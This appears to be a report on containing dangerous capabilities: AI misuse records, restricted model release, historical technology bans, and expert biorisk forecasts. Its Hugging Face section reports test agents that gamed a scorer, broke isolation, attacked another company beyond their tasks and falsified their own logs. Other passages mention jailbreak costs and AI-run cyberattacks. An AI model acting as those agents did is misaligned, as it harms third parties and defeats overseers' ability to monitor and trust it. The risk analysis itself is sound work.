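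Some of these attackers found new flaws, but Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. They used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, all of which defenders have known about for years. The known-routes claim therefore fails for ordinary computer networks, because many organizations haven't done the work of closing known routes. AI makes this neglect more dangerous by reducing the labour each attack takes, so targets once too small to bother with become worth attacking.

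### Google's and OpenAI's reports

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's own model, Gemini, and on the work of Mandiant, its business that responds to break-ins. Through Mandiant, Google sees some attacks from the victim's side, so it can find attacks that used a model other than Gemini. Its conclusions are still similar to Anthropic's. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarizes Google's September findings, and Anthropic likewise reports that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals whether a state is behind it.

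In November Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system named exploit_agent. Anthropic had already reported agents that broke into several victims' systems, working for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Whether Google's case was the first depends on how much human involvement "fully automated" allows. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. An alert security team might therefore catch them, though the tests on Zero Energy could not show whether one would.

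OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, observes that attackers rarely keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models at different stages. The chikungunya platform did this too. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a think tank. Each company decides which cases to publish, so we can't infer that OpenAI has fewer weapons engineers among its users than Anthropic.

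### The cases nobody records

A company can report only the misuse it detects. Twenty reported cases would mean 40 in total if the company catches half of them, and 2,000 if it catches one in a hundred. Nobody knows what share any AI company catches, but some operations escape notice for a while. An outside research group had to tip off Anthropic before it found a Russian propaganda operation that supplied daily content to a radio station in the Central African Republic.

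Some misuse also happens where no AI company can see it. The chikungunya platform hid its users' messages by using a service that doesn't store them. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network, and anyone who does all their work that way leaves no record with a developer.

Companies probably detect careless attackers more often than careful ones. Anthropic makes a similar point about biology, where it takes openly malicious requests as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. But Anthropic also published its most notable cases, which makes the average detected user look more dangerous than they are. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

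It is also hard to know what a blocked attempt would have led to. Google found attackers preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a wide scale, using an attack program it believes they developed with AI. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The attack might have failed anyway, or the attackers might have had another flaw in reserve. Similarly, the Yemeni group's rocket seems to have failed its test without a prior ban on the group. If the group had been banned before the test, the ban would have looked like the reason no rocket worked.

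Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing harmful use. This is encouraging and consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable. But Anthropic released these models partway through the period, and only selected organizations could use Mythos. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that the models are safe.

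The record is far too short to support a bounded-risk claim about catastrophes. Even if the risk of a catastrophe were a constant 53 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of four years passing without one. Lower estimates of the risk have to come from knowledge of the barriers an attacker would face.

### How long Mythos-level skill stayed scarce

Restricting a new capability can be worthwhile even if others soon match it, as long as defenders use the delay. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, because it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According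 to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations.

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI caught up sooner. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, and OpenAI was already running its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 8 July, so Anthropic's lead lasted at most about three months. But GPT-5.5 also withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, so this didn't make the same skill freely available to criminals.

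An open-weight model as skilled as Mythos would make the same capability freely available. The institute's latest tests put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. If that lag holds, counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive between early August and early November 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the institute's caution about the April jump in ability applies to it. GLM-5.2, the June model in the institute's tests, matched only closed models older than Mythos.

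Part of the lag depends on how easily others can copy a closed model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. The copy gains some of the original's abilities but none of its safeguards. Anthropic saw no such attempts against its Mythos models, which the public could not use. Limiting access may have delayed imitators as well as attackers, although it didn't stop OpenAI from developing similar abilities on its own.

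A Russian-speaking criminal also sought access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways in. All of these attempts failed, though the attacker did steal other companies' API keys. This is a rare record of access control withstanding a persistent attacker, though it covers only one.

The defenders used at least some of the time well. Mythos, for example, exposed the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it. Most flaws are harder to deal with because they are in software that people already use. Someone has to write a fix, and every owner has to install it. Until they do, attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. The thousands of flaws found therefore show how much work defenders had to do, and many of the organizations that had to do it were not among the roughly 200 invited.

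### The break-in at Hugging Face

Restricting who can use a model does not help if the model itself is the attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype never intended for release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, on a hacking test. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could exchange messages through a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. By 11 July about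 700 of them were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

The agents didn't need the attack to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They kept going because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. A defender trying to predict the attack from the agents' interests would also have had to predict this mistake. Agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway.

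Isolation failed at the shared service, which the designers had treated as harmless. It was meant to deliver software, and nobody had designed it to keep its users apart. The evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers relied on a similar oversight in a laboratory, but this failure was more serious because the agents attacked another company.

The agents also helped each other, which the simple probability model of repeated attempts leaves out. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. If each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, a thousand agents are more dangerous than a thousand independent attackers with the same starting skill. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's inquiry, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

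The agents also tried to undermine monitoring. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened, partly because the agents had written so many messages to each other.

Even this unusually well-documented case has gaps. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the agents' communications were missing from the data, and the inquiry did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The detailed reports came out on 26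 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), more than six weeks after the attack began.

OpenAI could close this route by giving every agent its own copy of the software service. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Agents need software, data and computing to do useful work, and every service that supplies these is another place where isolation can fail.

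## Past attempts to restrict dangerous technologies

AI companies have been trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from determined actors for only a few years, but governments have tried to restrict other technologies, from poison gas to computer code, for much longer. Their record is the closest thing to a long-term test of containment, though these technologies differ greatly from AI and from each other.

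### Whether people eventually build everything they can

People who think bans are futile can appeal to the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His reason is that general progress keeps making neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort succeeds. If he is right, a ban could only delay a capability.

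Bostrom doesn't present this as certain. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could have developed one and never did. The second case is hard to show from history, because a defender of the conjecture can reply that the missing technology is merely late. Some technologies arrive very late even when nobody bans them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s and that most of it was not built until 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts.

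Even if the conjecture is true, it weakens the case for prevention less than it seems to. The bounded-risk claim covers a stated number of years, *T*, so a ban that delays a weapon for 60 years is enough when *T* is 50. Bostrom also points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it. The conjecture is a bigger problem for relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology at all, if anyone expects that decision to last forever. The end of a long delay may also be dangerous. Sandberg observes that technologies generally get easier and spread, so an individual or a small group may eventually build the banned technology.

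### Sandberg's survey of bans

Sandberg's survey of attempts to restrict technology covers cases from nuclear weapons to margarine, which Canada banned from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

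Online gambling shows how much a single point of enforcement can achieve. A 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Gamblers could get around the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

Recreational drugs meet all the conditions for a ban to fail. After decades of policing, production and use are still widespread, and chemists design new drugs to fall outside the legal definitions. The bans did drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs. Sandberg thinks research and commerce are generally easier to stop than the technology itself, since researchers need funding, businesses fear lawsuits and criminals are already breaking the law. A ban on a dangerous technology may therefore drive out people who would have worked on a defence, while those determined to use the technology carry on.

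Low demand makes a ban much easier. A 1977 convention prohibits serious military weather modification. The technique had given poor results in Vietnam, and nobody has a useful weather weapon today. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross praised it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. Interest in these lasers seems low, though some developers have made lasers that dazzle, which may partly avoid the protocol's restrictions.

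Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight," though his survey includes no breach of the weather convention or of the bans on cloning people. But hardly anyone has tried to breach them, so we can't learn from them how a ban would fare against somebody determined.

### What kept nuclear weapons scarce

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one from public sources. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, because officials wanted to know how easily another country could get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints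 through facial expressions. After about three person-years of work, they had a detailed design for a plutonium bomb that would fit in a truck. One of them later recalled a senior colleague, James Frank, telling them that its explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The Nth Country Experiment is the usual evidence that secrecy can't keep bomb designs from spreading. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that it is such strong evidence. Two reviewers at the laboratory wrote that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted, and censors removed nearly everything more specific. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The records that the Archive published in 2025 are some evidence against his doubts. In them, Frank tells officials that the experiment's success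 is one of only two facts about it that are not secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The doubt matters for a terrorist group, but much less for a government, which can hire more physicists and test the result. A government's main difficulty would be making the plutonium. The experiment's estimate included a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, typically costing $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and it is also the first barrier in Mueller's chain.

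Design may have been a higher barrier than the experiment suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos during the war because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented, and making them again would be rather like inventing them again. Nobody has tried this, but the argument qualifies Bostrom's idea that an invention, once drawn from the urn, can't be put back.

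In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Dozens of others could have built or acquired them. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and those that already had them promised to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

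Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, so the gap between the 25 nuclear states he feared and the ten that emerged doesn't measure what these restrictions achieved. Scarce material can't fully explain why dozens of countries that could have built a bomb didn't. Many had an ally's promise of protection, and Sandberg thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that governments adopted the measures they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Control of material has mostly held back those who couldn't make it themselves. It also has to stop any group that wants to use a bomb and doesn't care about alliances or trade, because political incentives give such a group no reason to hold back.

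### The A. Q. Khan network

The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan got around the controls by building a secret network to buy parts for his country's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He then used the same network to sell centrifuge technology. In 1987, Iranian officials in Dubai paid about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the designs and later came back for actual machines. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

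Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant from A.Q. Khan's network, with 10,000 centrifuges and about a million parts. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how the network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of the parts. The network also sold Libya uranium gas and a warhead design. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts, the factory's fourth shipment, from the ship BBC China at the Italian port of Taranto. Western intelligence services already had informants inside the network. Libya renounced its weapons programme within three months of the seizure.

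The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) suggests that Libya was far from building a bomb. Libya had turned down Khan's first offer, in 1984, because the work seemed too demanding for its scientists and industry. It didn't successfully test a centrifuge until October 2000. The parts it received for its large order of centrifuges never included the rotating ones, and much of its equipment had barely been unpacked. Inspectors concluded that Libya couldn't design or manufacture the components of a nuclear weapon, even though it had paid for a design.

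Khan's other customers made more progress. Iran based its enrichment plant at Natanz on his machines and has since developed at least ten models of its own. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads. RUSI cautions that experts still disagree about how much Khan contributed, because a determined state might have succeeded without him. His help may have saved these countries some years of work rather than made their programs possible.

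Investigators never fully established what A. Q. Khan's nuclear network sold (Laufer, 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easy to pass on. Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him immediately (Los Angeles Times, *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*).

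Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the controls are weakening. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which has no credible civilian use according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). The IAEA has since lost track of this stockpile, and Iran gave it no access for inspections in the period before the EU's September 2026 statement. In November the agency didn't know exactly where one underground Iranian site was, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Fissile material is probably the best chokepoint any dangerous technology has had, but controlling it requires knowing where it is.

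Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no terrorist has exploded one. The controls have not blocked every known way to get a weapon, but the resulting harm has so far been political.

### Treaties against poison and disease

An international agreement banned poison gas in war in 1899, but armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War. The later conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) also prohibit making or storing them. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks such agreements were possible partly because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had, so monitoring seemed less essential. Only the chemical convention provides for monitoring, because soldiers considered chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield than biological ones. The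 biological convention therefore has no inspectors, even though the weapons it covers can spread by themselves.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but the Syrian air force still killed more than 80 people with sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017, four years after Syria joined.

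Trager argues that the conventions matter even when states violate them. Scientists can't admit to working on biological weapons, and Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to have them. He grants that nobody can be certain what states would have done without a convention. The stigma probably stops much casual interest, but it had little effect on a state that could build its own laboratories and keep its scientists quiet.

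The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group pursuing biological weapons. It had money and recruited scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive discovered outside a government. The cult worked with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera and Q fever, and continued despite repeated failures. As far as investigators know, none of this work killed anybody.

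Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In March 1994 the cult tried to assassinate a rival religious leader with sarin, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June it killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The cult had also built a plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but couldn't keep it working.

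Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult, and his team interviewed some of its members on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that the cult's biological and chemical programmes differed because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow the recipe. Libya lacked the same tacit knowledge. Without it, the cult could not make biological weapons work, so it switched to chemical ones, which it could manage. The resulting attack was terrible for those on the trains, but far smaller than the cult had hoped.

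It is unclear how much comfort to take from this. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* stresses how few cases there are to learn from. Bleek knows of only one other non-state effort to make and spread anthrax, the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI blamed those on a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. The rich cult full of beginners failed, while the attacker, whom investigators believed to have the right training, succeeded with a small quantity. How well the skill barrier works therefore depends on how well people who already have the skill are screened.

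### Encryption as a munition

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, because it feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it. It classified encryption software as a weapon and let companies freely export most products only if they used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by searching through them on his institute's computers.

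The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a program called PGP, which encrypted messages with much longer keys than US export rules generally allowed, and copies spread round the world over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government also promoted an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip while disabling that access. The government dropped most of the export controls in 2000.

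Sandberg blames the failure on how easily people could move algorithms and code, and on the growth of trade over the internet. The controls did leave ordinary foreign customers with poor security, because American companies sold weakened products abroad for years, but anybody who cared enough could download PGP. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

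The spread of encryption is strong evidence that a government can't keep useful code inside its borders. Encryption helps criminals hide, but it also protects online payments, and its spread has not caused anything like a catastrophe. We therefore can't infer from this case how much harder governments would have tried to contain code that could kill a million people.

### He Jiankui's edited embryos

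In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit had called such attempts irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the risks and society had reached a broad consensus, and many countries prohibited them.

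The consensus against editing human embryos made the work hard to fund and publish openly, but it was still technically possible. Gene editing needs no reactor, only a laboratory, a fertility clinic and willing parents. A Chinese court found that He Jiankui's team had forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan and had not raised a public alarm. Low demand and general disapproval had deterred everyone else, but they did not stop He Jiankui, who was prepared to ignore them.

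A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. For at least five years after the conviction, nobody else announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo. But demand remains, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

Three children now live with genetic changes whose effects nobody can fully predict. One known offender worldwide is a very good record for most laws, but it would be a complete failure for a technology in Bostrom's "easy nukes" class.

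### Whether AI is more like uranium or code

Several proposals for governing AI copy the nuclear system. Vermeer thinks that model would suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that somebody can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he prefers the model used for genetic engineering, and he advises caution about copying the approach to encryption. His main reason is that physical things are far easier to govern than information. By Sandberg's conditions, AI resembles physical things in some ways and information in others.

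| Technology | Large, visible infrastructure | Low demand | Single point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for making the material | No, though many states choose to do without | No, but few places make the material |
| Biological weapons | No | Among most states | No |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No |
| Embryo editing | No | Fairly low so far | No, though clinics are a partial one |
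| Training a leading AI model | Yes | No | Partly, because few firms make the chips |
| Running a copied AI model | Depends on the model's size | No | No |

Training a leading model requires data centres that are about as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor. But every new bomb needs more uranium, whereas a developer has to train a model only once, and anyone with the weights can then copy them for almost nothing. Controlling chips can delay the first model with a dangerous capability and limit how many copies people run, but it can't make later copies as hard to obtain as the first. Trager sees the same division in autonomous weapons, where building drone swarms requires industrial capacity but the software spreads by copying. He thinks there are still opportunities to restrict the software, especially if a regime can punish those who spread it.

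AI also differs from uranium and ordinary code because a trained model can store skill in a file. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can store and copy in documents or computer files. Khan's drawings were explicit knowledge, but Libya lacked the tacit skill to use them. Somebody who downloads a model that can break into computer networks doesn't have to learn how to do it, so they don't face the barrier that did much to stop Libya and Aum Shinrikyo. That barrier remains for hands-on work. Hong and colleagues found that most of their novices failed at the laboratory bench with or without a chatbot.

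This evidence comes from a handful of cases, which aren't a fair sample because people write about the famous bans. The record may leave out some of the most successful restrictions, since a technology that secrecy suppressed completely would leave little trace. Sandberg thinks that American secrecy orders on patents have been effective at keeping inventions out of public view.

The historical record cannot include the worst possible failures, because nobody would have survived to record them. Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone has been either 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent since 1946. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92 per cent at the lower figure and 9 per cent at the higher. Survival is about ten times as likely at the lower figure, but it may be weaker evidence for that figure than it seems, because anyone able to ask the question must be alive whichever figure is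 true. Bostrom, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković call this kind of blind spot an anthropic shadow. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the evidence of survival because of it.

If terrorists had set off a nuclear bomb in a city, billions of people would have survived to record it, so the absence of such an attack is ordinary evidence about how hard the bomb is to make. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, several politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. A quarter of a century later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened. The absence of past misuse is not reassuring in the same way for a technology whose first serious misuse would kill everyone.

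## Expert forecasts of how much risk safeguards remove

As far as anyone knows, AI has not yet helped anybody start an epidemic, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases and have to rely on people's judgement. Since 2025 several groups have asked experts how likely an AI-assisted disaster is, and some have also asked how much less likely it would be with particular safeguards in place. The bounded-risk claim needs this kind of estimate.

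### A human-caused epidemic in 2028

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, first assuming that AI had gained a specified ability, and then assuming that certain safeguards were in place.

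The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column shows the total risk over fifty years if each yearly risk stayed the same.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (the experts' overall forecast) | 0.3% | 14% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 47% |
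| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% | 18% |

The safeguards were of two kinds. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require the makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The share of the added risk that these measures would remove is

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89 per cent

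The remaining risk is about a third higher than the overall forecast. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* puts the 0.4 per cent next to the 1.5 per cent from the virology test, but the two figures come from different scenarios.

The 89 per cent is a rough figure because it comes from subtracting medians, and the median expert in one scenario may not be the median expert in another. The 0.3 per cent already includes some chance that AI would gain dangerous abilities by 2028, so it is not strictly the risk without capable AI. DNA screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, so part of the reduction may come from preventing attacks that don't involve AI.

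Even if the figure is right, it applies only if the measures are adopted, and the experts did not predict that they would be. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months, and in FAR.AI's tests a universal jailbreak for the weakest of four leading models cost $58.

### From laboratory skill to epidemic

A median forecast doesn't show how an expert got from a laboratory skill to 100,000 deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the steps for one narrow case, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of education by the share who could make a virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic.

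Righetti then supposes that AI can coach people in laboratory work and help them plan an attack. Among the roughly 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the share who could make a virus rises from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Across all groups, the number of people who could do so rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Righetti estimates about 0.06 attempts a year per million of these graduates, compared with 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology. These rates are not far from the one in ten million that Sotos used, but they also rest largely on judgement.

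Righetti's 90 per cent range for the risk with AI is very wide, running from 0.15 per cent, which is the central estimate without AI, to 13 per cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower medians of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. These figures are of the same order as those in the epidemic study, but they are not independent confirmation, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run Righetti's survey.

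### Whether governments would adopt the safeguards

Two of the measures in the epidemic forecast, closed weights and DNA screening, would be legal requirements, and experts on AI policy have been pessimistic about strict laws. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior participant to sway the others, and reading the reasons helps people notice when they disagree only because they understood a question differently.

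RAND's 24 participants, all based in the United States, assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The panel was unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round it had become more sceptical about feasibility. It thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

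The panel could give a measure a low rating even if it thought the measure would prevent harm. Mandatory audits, for example, might work very well but get a low rating because the panel doubted that Congress would require them. Still, the two studies together are discouraging, because biologists and biosecurity experts expected a large reduction in risk from a package that depends on legal requirements, while policy experts had little faith in strict requirements for AI developers. The conflict is greater for closed weights than for DNA screening, because screening requirements would apply to a different industry.

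The panel also met more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that this year's incidents have pushed voters and officials to confront the risks of AI. If so, strict laws may be more feasible now than the panel thought.

A larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts from around the world about 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 21 per cent chance that the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030. Their average estimate fell to 12 per cent if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. By these estimates, such efforts would remove about 43 per cent of the total risk. The comparable figure in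 the influenza scenario is 68 per cent, since 0.4 is 68 per cent less than 1.25.

There are good reasons for the two studies to differ. In the larger study, a catastrophe could be either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody might qualify, and DNA screening does nothing against cyberattacks. It also described the efforts only briefly, to avoid steering the experts towards a particular answer, so they may have had quite different policies in mind. The study cautions that its percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

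### Nine predictions about a first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

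In the interview with Pazzanese, Casper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attacker to use either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. On this view, the developer failures that matter most are protecting a hosted model badly and publishing the weights of a dangerous one. Governments contribute by allowing either.

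This expectation fits FAR.AI's prices, but it would be hard to disprove. It rules out only closed AI models with good safeguards, and after an attack people will be tempted to call any safeguard that failed a poor one. A fair test would require someone to grade the safeguards before an attack, as FAR.AI has begun to do.

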